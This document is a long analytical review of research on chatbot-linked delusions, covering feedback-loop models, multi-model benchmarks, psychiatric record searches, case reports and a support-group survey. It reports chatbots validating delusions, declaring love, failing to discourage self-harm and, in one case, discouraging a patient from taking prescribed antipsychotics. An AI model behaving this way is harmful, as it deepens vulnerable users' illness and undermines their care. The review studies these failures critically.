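Every delusional message gives a push along two of these pathways, one to each speaker. The push then fades by a fixed proportion with each turn of the speaker it affects, and pushes that arrive before the earlier ones have faded add up. For a given pathway, the accumulated influence *z* follows this rule:

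*z* (now) = e^(−λ) × (*z* (one turn ago) + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ sets the half-life, which is the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to disappear. Each *z* is then multiplied by a coefficient and added to the speaker's baseline. For a typical user:

log-odds of a delusional message = −2.98 + 1.25 × *z* (chatbot to user) + 1.01 × *z* (user to self)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% chance and negative numbers mean a lower chance. The chatbot's equation has the same form, with a baseline of −2.57. The table's last two columns are also in log-odds. The fourth applies the rule above to a single delusional message, and the fifth gives the average influence in the real conversations.

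| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Push on the next message | Average influence in the logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

For a user with no delusional messages so far, the baseline of −2.98 means about a 5% chance that the next message endorses a delusion. A single delusional reply from the chatbot raises that chance to about 8%. The reply adds only 0.53 because, in the formula, its influence fades once before it reaches the user's next message. Adding the full coefficient of 1.25 would give −1.73, or about 15%. Even if every reply were delusional, this pathway alone would raise the chance only to about 11%.

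Users have a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it has on them. One delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7% to about 21%. This effect fades so fast that by the third turn it is smaller than the chatbot's effect on the user (0.06 compared with 0.09).

To test the rival view, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and refitted the model. The fit became much worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom (anything above about 8 is significant at the usual 5% level). So the chatbot's earlier messages help predict what the user writes, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

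### Why the chatbot's own messages matter most

The strongest influence in the logs was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. The coefficient for this effect isn't especially large, but the effect lasts. Summed over all later turns, one delusional chatbot message adds about 4 units to the log-odds that the chatbot's later messages are delusional, compared with about 0.9 for the user's. Chatbots also endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did. By the statistical model's averages, a chatbot whose recent messages were all delusional has about an 80% chance of producing another delusional message, even if the user has stopped saying anything delusional.

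This makes sense because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one and usually take up more of it than the user's messages do. The paper concludes that sycophancy has received too much of the blame compared with consistency. It recommends testing whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

Some of this apparent self-influence may come from how the researchers labelled the messages. The language model that applied the labels was given the three preceding messages as context, so it may have been more likely to flag an ambiguous message that followed three delusional ones. A persistent topic can also look like self-influence. If a user asks for ten chapters of a prophecy, the chatbot will produce ten delusional-sounding messages in a row, even if the earlier ones don't influence the later ones.

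### Why prediction isn't proof

The test against the one-way model is a version of the Granger causality test. One series "Granger-causes" a second if adding its past values to the second's own past values improves predictions of the second. The authors acknowledge that, despite the name, this can happen without any causal influence.

In these logs, the chatbot's messages could help predict the user's next message even if they had no effect on the user. Suppose a user becomes more and more convinced of a theory over a sleepless night, but each message only gets a yes-or-no label. The labels miss most of that change. The chatbot responds to the full wording of the user's messages, so its replies may reflect the growing conviction better than the labels do. The test results count against the simplest rival view, that the chatbot's messages add no information at all, but a version in which they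 reveal what is already happening to the user could still be true.

### Do love and sentience keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues used a regression to relate the features of a message to how much of the conversation was still to come. Conversations tended to continue longer after romantic messages and messages about the chatbot's sentience. Augustin and colleagues note that the same was true after chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion.

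Chatbot messages about love or consciousness may keep people in the conversation. It is harder for users to close a chat when the chatbot has just said it loves them, particularly if they believe that a new chat will erase it. But the cause could also be the user's involvement, since people who are already deeply involved have longer conversations and are likely to reach these subjects. It is also possible that neither causes the other, and a few very lonely users both talk for longer and talk more about love. Developers could test whether declarations of love prolong conversations by turning them off for a random half of users and comparing how long people stay. This would avoid the ethical problem of provoking delusions.

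### Fifteen chatbots and the same thirty messages

Researchers can at least keep the user's messages the same while varying the chatbot. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The imaginary user begins with work stress and a question about online privacy. By day 10 he is asking whether someone is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts. He later becomes psychotic, and AI is part of his delusion. Four trained psychology students rated each reply, and the researchers used the median rating.

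| Model | First day it treated the messages as a possible mental health problem | First day it advised a break from the chatbot | Days with that advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | never | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 | 22 | 1 |
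| GPT-4o | 22 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 | never | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 29 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models (Flash and Pro) | never | never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill almost at once and told him to leave. They consider this premature because on day 3 he had only slept badly and worried about being watched. The two GPT-5.1 models identified the problem but never suggested a break from the chatbot. A third group, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table, identified it only after three weeks or more. The four models in the last row never identified it and kept engaging with the delusion. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 appear in none of these groups, although they arguably did best. Opus 4.5 combined emotional support with advice to step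 away, though the raters agreed poorly about what counted as support.

Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which never recognised the problem even though the older Claude Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 eventually did. Each model had only one conversation, so a difference of a few days between two models could be chance.

The script is fixed, so on day 20 the user sends the same message whether the chatbot has been encouraging him or urging him to see a doctor. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it means the study can't show that any of them made the user worse. It also can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of its content, because the messages become more disturbed as the conversation gets longer. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier simulated benchmark, has the same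 limitations. Its user moves through planned phases, with early delusions in turns 4 to 6 and firmer, grander ones in turns 7 to 9.

A conversation's content seems to matter separately from its length. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) pairs each conversation between a chatbot and a distressed, delusional user with a matching one in which the user is equally distressed but not delusional. In its main example, the model identifies the risk and intervenes in the non-delusional version, but validates self-harm as meaningful in the delusional one.

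### Same message, longer history

To isolate the effect of length, researchers need to keep the user's latest message the same and change the conversation before it. Nicholls and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, giving five models a history taken from a single simulated conversation and coding 200 test items by hand. According to Sterna and colleagues, the accumulated history changed how the models behaved. But the study used only one underlying conversation, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises.

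*DelusionEval*, which replays excerpts from real logs, is better suited to the question. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation added before each excerpt. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, so some of the increase could come from losing the excerpts with less history.

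Conversation length seems to affect GPT-5.4 beyond giving it more bad replies to imitate. When the researchers controlled for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour in question, each additional 100 messages still went with about 4 percentage points more delusional content, 6 points more expressions of love, friendship or a unique bond, and 4 points less discouragement of harm. Sycophancy didn't clearly change. The researchers didn't repeat these runs on other models. One possible reason for the effect is that developers test mostly on short conversations, as Dohnány and colleagues suspected.

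The table shows the share of replies with each behaviour in the main test, which used histories of up to 20 messages. The excerpts come from harmful stretches of conversation, so these shares are not rates for everyday use.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
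| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 53.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
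| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and then much better by GPT-5.4. The newer version of Google's Gemini Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as the older one, while the cheaper Flash-Lite got worse. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest and largest Claude model in the test, expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the small Haiku 4.5. A low score for delusions doesn't make a model safe, since Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed them but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

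GPT-5.4 also escalated when a user reminded it of a promise to make it feel things, replying that this might be "the most important thing anyone has said to me". Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Qwen's larger model often reasoned that it could play along because the conversation was fiction.

The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, so the rankings may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

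### How realistic are the simulated users?

*DelusionEval* replays real users' messages, but they were written in reply to a different chatbot, so nobody answers the model being tested. Small improvements or failures might add up if a real user responded to them, but a replay can't capture that.

In *AI Psychosis*, the study of Reddit users, GPT-5-nano imitated each user based on five of their old posts. These simulated users then talked to GPT-5 and to two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B, for 34 turns, with each side responding to the other. A classifier called DelusionScore rated the language from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.018 to 0.021 per turn for users modelled on people from forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and fell by 0.012 to 0.014 per turn for the control users. The paper's text gives an average fall of 0.018, which doesn't match its table.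 GPT-5 did no better than the two small models.

The size of the rise is doubtful. With an average score of 0.75, a steady climb of 0.021 per turn would end above 1, the top of the scale. The score is also a loose measure, because the researchers trained the classifier to tell posts on those forums from posts on forums about topics like cooking. Some of those forums are about feeling detached or unreal, which people can describe at length without having a delusion.

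In a second, more informative set of conversations, the researchers showed the chatbot the user's current DelusionScore before each reply. The chatbots became more cautious, and the scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The simulated users were of the same kind as before, so the change must have come from the chatbots' replies. This kind of experiment, which the chat logs can't provide, supports the feedback loop, at least when the users are language models.

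It is unclear whether real people would respond the same way. The researchers checked whether the simulated users wrote like the people they imitated. On measures of word use, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.80 with the right person's posts and 0.61 to 0.70 with a random person's. This tests style, but a model can copy someone's style without the beliefs it expresses changing as that person's would. Language models that imitate people also tend to be agreeable, as chatbots do, so two models may escalate more easily than a person and a chatbot. Simulated users based on five Reddit posts also have no equivalent of Brooks's worried brother or the second chatbot he could consult.

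*The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests training simulated users on real delusional conversations. That could make them more realistic, but the logs come from only 19 people, most of whom talked to GPT-4o, so the simulated users might learn how people respond to GPT-4o in particular.

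## What do medical records show about who is harmed?

Medical records contain diagnoses and psychiatric histories, which chat logs rarely include and simulated users don't have. However, the records often contain only a sentence or two about the chatbot. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use.

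### The Vanderbilt patients

The researchers extracted notes containing AI-related keywords and kept only those of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples of the keywords. Two researchers then read the notes, discarded irrelevant matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. In the group the paper labels "AI psychosis", the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Another group had delusions about AI, but their notes mentioned no chatbot use. The rest had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. The two raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications, and a third researcher settled the disagreements.

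| | Psychosis worsened by chatbot use | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | Neutral chatbot use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Male | 68% | 50% | 88% |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| Bipolar disorder with psychotic features | 25% | 11% | 18% |
| Schizophrenia | 25% | 18% | 47% |

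The patients who used chatbots were younger than those who only had delusions about AI, and about twice as likely to be in a first episode. If chatbots only supplied a theme for delusions, as radio and television did, the two groups should look much alike.

Age might explain some of this, since psychosis often begins in early adulthood and young people use chatbots a lot. But the neutral users were almost as young, and only 3 of those 17 were in a first episode. A bigger worry is that the high share of first episodes could partly reflect what clinicians ask new patients. When someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, clinicians ask about the preceding weeks in detail, and long nights with ChatGPT are likely to come up. Asking a chatbot for recipes is more likely to come up at a routine appointment with someone who has had schizophrenia for years.

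A first episode also doesn't mean that the person was healthy before. Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as the first if the patient was seeing a psychiatric service about psychotic symptoms for the first time, however long the symptoms had lasted. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment but only 11 had been through an earlier psychotic episode, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have been treated before, presumably for something other than psychosis.

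This helps explain the roles that the researchers assigned to the chatbot, using the typology by Flathers and colleagues. The chatbot was classed as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in 6 (21%) and a catalyst in a previously healthy person in only 3. One case fitted no role. The chatbot was not classed as a co-author in any case, which is surprising because Moore and colleagues found a lot of joint storytelling in chat logs. The likely reason is that clinicians' notes seldom include the dialogue needed to tell who contributed what.

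Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because "they are hungry for answers" about their strange new experiences (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). If she is right, the illness comes first and leads people to the chatbot, which may then make the illness worse.

According to Psychiatric News, the study began because Vanderbilt's clinicians were seeing more patients with delusions about AI. But Torous told Harvard Gazette that emergency departments and clinics looked "very different" from the press coverage. These impressions could both be accurate, because 28 patients in 40 months is fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, and most of its psychiatrists could easily have seen none.

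### More cases after GPT-4o

Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this timing coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but say their study can't establish causation.

The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. At a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have come after the release. The rate rose from about one case every four months to about one a month, though the earlier rate is very uncertain because it is based on only four cases.

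Growth in use explains some of the rise in cases. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2023 to 49% in 2026. The share grew by about half, while the rate of cases more than quadrupled. But the number of people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day may have grown much faster than the number who use one at all.

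Clinicians also became more alert after the press reports of 2025, which makes them more likely to ask patients about ChatGPT and write down the answer. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that by January 2026 more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had described their experiences with patients' chatbot use to The New York Times.

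The timing is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was to blame. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and some of those patients may have used a later model. A month-by-month count, which the article doesn't give, would be more informative. If GPT-4o was to blame, cases should have become rarer as people moved to other models, whereas growing awareness would have kept raising the count. The article also doesn't say how many of the neutral mentions came after May 2024, which would help because GPT-4o's flattery can't explain a rise in those.

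### A wider range of harms in Denmark

Østergaard, the psychiatrist who warned about chatbots in 2023, led a similar search of notes from the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, with his colleagues Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, first posted in November 2025, covers more than 10 million notes on 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each suggested by ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT".

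The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and judged whether chatbot use had potentially contributed to the patient's symptoms, which is a low bar. They decided it had in 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6, and eating disorders in 5. Mania, depression, anxiety, obsessions and compulsions, and several other problems were each the main problem in fewer than five patients. Olsen and colleagues could not give exact numbers for these or describe individual cases because doing so might have identified patients.

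Delusions made up less than a third of the Danish cases. The Vanderbilt study would have missed most of the other cases because it included only patients with a psychotic disorder, and Moore and colleagues included only chat logs that contained delusions. Some of the other harms also develop differently from delusions. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes patients who used chatbots to fixate on calories or used them compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts. A chatbot can reinforce either habit even if its answers are accurate and it doesn't flatter the user.

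The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Nobody measured whether these patients got better, or whether the 38 would have been well without a chatbot.

In *New research*, Aarhus University's press release about the study, Østergaard says "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The caution seems sensible, but the study can't establish that chatbots caused harm, since the researchers did not compare patients who used them with similar patients who didn't. Notes about harmful use became more frequent over the period, but Østergaard attributes part of that increase to greater awareness among staff.

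### Three cases with the chat text

Record searches give numbers but almost no conversation. In a few published cases, however, clinicians or parents read what the chatbot had written.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and had no history of psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

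She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

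Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to using ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". The belief about her brother returned three months after the first episode, following a journey with little sleep, and she needed another short hospital stay.

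Pierre and colleagues note that the second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests its role may have been more coincidental than causal. They still conclude from the first conversation that ChatGPT helped the delusion form. The patient's sleep loss and stimulant medication preceded both episodes, so they are at least as plausible a cause as anything ChatGPT wrote. ChatGPT most clearly contributed to the content of the belief, by giving her technical-sounding reasons to think she could reach her brother.

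*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his 30s with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He was also under stress from work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years before. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

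The patient gave his doctors a transcript that starts after the drug use and continues into his time in the emergency department. GPT-4o offered some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but mostly it praised him, writing, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania "usually comes with a loss of insight" and treated his question as a sign of strength. By that reasoning, any patient who asks whether he is ill can take the question as evidence that he isn't. Brooks received similar reassurance whenever he asked whether he was delusional.

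ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused it and told staff the chatbot's advice had influenced him. This is the most concrete harm in the three cases, because the transcript and the clinical record both document it. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he agreed to take the drug once he was on the ward. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks and later spent six weeks in a private unit, where he stopped the medication against advice and still recovered.

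Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man described a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He later sent the same prompt to another company's model and got a reply suggesting that he talk to a doctor.

**A replacement friend.** *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She had grandiose delusions, believed that others could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Most reported chatbot cases do not involve such hallucinations.

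Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up five hours a night talking to it and that it was "like a replacement friend".

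The girl was lonely, had experienced bullying, anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and had a family history of mood disorder. She was also under pressure at school, probably had a virus, and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her manic symptoms cleared up within three weeks of treatment at home. About two months after she first fell ill, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Given that diagnosis and her family history, she would probably have become ill at some point without a chatbot, though perhaps not at 13. Aquilina summarises the log without quoting the chatbot's replies, so readers can't judge how strongly it pushed the idea of special powers.

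### Who seems to be vulnerable

Of the risk factors, early psychosis has the best evidence, because the Vanderbilt study at least compared groups. The evidence for the others comes mainly from individual cases and from what psychiatrists already know about psychosis.

Mania or suspected mania appears in all three case reports, and a quarter of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. People with mania sleep little, talk constantly and have grand ideas that other people soon tire of. These symptoms might make a chatbot a bad companion for them, but would also lead them to use one more. Heavy use during a manic episode may therefore be a result of the illness, at least at first.

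Sleep loss also preceded hospital treatment in all three cases. The woman in Pierre and colleagues' report lost sleep because of her work before she opened ChatGPT. The 13-year-old lost some of her sleep because she was talking to the chatbot. Losing sleep this way could harm a person prone to mania whatever the chatbot said, so a less flattering chatbot would solve only part of the problem.

Drugs and stimulants are prominent in the published cases. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports another patient who had AI-related and substance-induced psychosis at the same time. Yet only 1 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had substance-induced psychosis as the main diagnosis. Doctors choose which cases to write up, so a handful of reports can make a risk factor look more common than it is. The Vanderbilt figure may be too low, because it leaves out patients who had taken drugs or stimulants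 but had a different main diagnosis.

The records don't clearly show whether young people or men are more likely to be harmed. The median age was about 28 in both the Vanderbilt and the Danish cases, but it was also 28 among all 126 Danish patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Men made up two thirds of the Vanderbilt cases, but an even larger share of the neutral users.

The medical evidence for isolation is weaker than its prominence in press accounts might suggest. A Canadian clinician writing in Future of Good's *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ are emerging* explains that loneliness raises the risk of psychosis and that a chatbot may ease it briefly while displacing human company. That fits the 13-year-old well. But the man in Shah and Morrin's report had a partner and a friend who took him to hospital. He says he began to ignore his family, friends and doctors as he got deeper into the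 conversation, so his isolation came during the episode.

Knowing how chatbots work didn't protect everyone. The patient described by Pierre and colleagues had worked with language models and understood them well, although they cite research that links lower AI literacy with greater enthusiasm for AI. She also described a lifelong tendency towards "magical thinking", which may have mattered more than her AI literacy.

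Nearly all of these factors raise the risk of psychosis or mania in people who have never used a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots add to that risk, researchers would need to follow people who share a risk factor, such as patients with bipolar disorder, and compare heavy chatbot users with the rest.

### Why records miss cases

A record search finds a case only if the person seeks care, someone mentions the chatbot, the clinician writes it down, and the note contains one of the search terms.

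Many people don't tell anyone about their chatbot use. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About one in five had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Seeing a doctor doesn't solve this, because young people who had recently talked to one about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot this way. But these were mostly ordinary users, and someone in the middle of a delusion may talk about the chatbot constantly, as the man in the emergency department did.

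Clinicians could make up for this by asking patients about AI use, but Kahlon and colleagues report that the question is not yet standard when a patient first comes in. KUOW's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* covers a call in JAMA Psychiatry for therapists to ask routinely, which suggests that most do not yet do so.

Even when a clinician asks about chatbot use, the note may be too short to be useful. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, gives "uses ChatGPT" as an example of an entry from which the next reader learns very little. It recommends recording how many hours a day the patient uses the chatbot, what for, and whether it has changed any important beliefs or treatment decisions. A researcher who found only "uses ChatGPT" would have to class the patient as neutral or guess.

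The Danish study's search terms would also have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini or Character.AI. Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". There probably are more, but the study provides no way to estimate how many.

Harmless chatbot use probably goes unrecorded even more often than harmful use, because clinicians have little reason to note that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. Of the 45 Vanderbilt patients with recorded chatbot use, 28 had got worse, but this doesn't show that chatbots harm most people with psychosis who use them. About half of Americans use chatbots, so the true number of neutral users among the patients studied must be far higher than the remaining 17.

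A survey of psychologists also suggests that the notes leave a lot out. Scientific American reports that 15% told the American Psychological Association about patients who had developed delusional thinking associated with AI use. The figure is a share of psychologists, not patients, and it depends on what they remember and what each considers delusional. Many of these patients may never have been diagnosed with psychosis. Brooks is now in therapy, but without such a diagnosis the Vanderbilt search would have excluded him, however much his therapist wrote about ChatGPT.

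## What can accounts from users and their families establish?

People who recover at home and never see a psychiatrist may still tell a support group what happened. The best-known collection of such accounts belongs to the Human Line Project, which Étienne Brisson founded in Quebec in March 2025, while his relative was in a psychiatric hospital. Patriquin (2025) reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that Brisson wrote two questionnaires, one about the respondent's own experience and one about a friend's or relative's. He sent them to more than 100 people, including Allan Brooks, who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. By November 2025 the group had documented more than 240 cases. Chandra and colleagues give a later total of almost 300.

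### What 185 people reported

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses answers that people submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. The group removed names and contact details and passed the answers to King's College London, where pairs of clinicians coded them. Affected users submitted 137 first-hand reports, and people close to them submitted 100 second-hand reports. After the researchers discarded duplicates, empty responses and reports with too little detail, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports remained. Parents, siblings and other first-degree relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand reports, and partners wrote 27.

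| Finding | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delusions | 102 | 55.1% of all 185 |
| Grandiose beliefs | 58 | 56.9% of the 102 with delusions |
| Persecutory beliefs | 35 | 34.3% of the 102 |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 47 | 46.1% of the 102 |
| Religious beliefs | 18 | 17.6% of the 102 |
| Mystical beliefs about technology | 17 | 16.7% of the 102 |
| Scientific or pseudoscientific discovery | 16 | 15.7% of the 102 |
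| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 50 | 49.0% of the 102 |
| Isolation | 105 | 56.8% of all 185 |
| Relationship breakdown | 61 | 33.0% of all 185 |
| Hospital admission | 39 | 21.1% of all 185 |
| Job loss | 31 | 16.8% of all 185 |
| Death by suicide | 4 | 4.4% of the 90 second-hand reports |

The group's own tally is higher. Irish Tech News quotes a March 2026 Guardian article that gives 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests. The tally probably includes cases from before the survey began. But the clinicians found nine arrests in the survey alone, so the tally cannot simply be the survey's cases plus earlier ones.

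### Why relatives report more isolation

Users and their relatives gave quite different accounts. The table shows how often each group's reports mentioned each feature and which questions about it were on the two forms.

| Feature | First-hand | Second-hand | Gap in percentage points | What the forms asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 53.9 | Tick-box on both; extra question on the second-hand form |
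| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 37.9 | No direct question on either |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 28.9 | Tick-box for divorce on both; the extra question on isolation also mentions relationships |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | 28.8 | Direct question on the second-hand form only |
| New mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 27.3 | Medical history on the first-hand form only |
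| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% | 25.6 | No direct question on either |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 13.8 | Tick-box on both |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | 2.2 | Tick-box on both; also an example in a free-text question on the first-hand form |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | −20.0 | Chatbot's replies on the first-hand form only |

The researchers suggest two explanations. People with a delusion may not report it because they lack insight, meaning awareness that their beliefs could be a symptom. Relatives may also write in about more severe or conspicuous cases. Another possible explanation, based on the forms, is that users and relatives answered different questions.

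The forms' wording probably explains much of the gap in reported isolation. Both forms listed isolation among the harms to tick, but the second-hand form also asked whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. Harms that both forms listed only as tick-boxes had much smaller gaps, such as 6 points for financial loss and 12 for divorce.

Some of the remaining difference may arise because users and relatives see the same situation differently. Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day may not feel alone, but their partner will notice that they talk less at home. The survey can't separate this from the effect of the extra question, because only relatives were asked it. The overall figure of 56.8% depends heavily on who wrote in. If relatives and friends had sent three quarters of the reports, and each group's answers had stayed the same,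 the figure would have been about 71%.

The figures for belief in AI consciousness have a similar problem. The second-hand form asked whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real. The first-hand form asked what the AI had claimed about itself, but not whether the user believed it. Belief in AI consciousness was still the most common theme in users' own reports, with 16 mentions against 10 for religious beliefs. It is therefore probably the most common theme overall, though by a smaller margin than the combined figures suggest.

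There is less support for the idea that relatives described much more severe cases. Hospital admission, involuntary admission (8.4% and 8.9%) and loss of a home (9.5% and 8.9%) were each about equally common in both kinds of report. All four deaths were in second-hand reports, but people who died could not have reported their own cases. The 11 divorces and five losses of child custody were also all in second-hand reports. This suggests worse family outcomes in those cases, but it may also mean that spouses whose marriages have ended are especially likely to fill in the form.

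Impaired insight is a better explanation for the gap in reported grandiose beliefs, which neither form asked about directly. Embarrassment could have the same effect, since it's easier to write that a relative believed he was a prophet than to write that you did. But impaired insight probably matters most by affecting who fills in a form at all. Users who are still sure that they have freed a conscious machine have no reason to report harm to a support group, so only their relatives will. Consistent with this, 24 second-hand reports mention ongoing symptoms, compared with six first-hand ones.

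### When silence looks like absence

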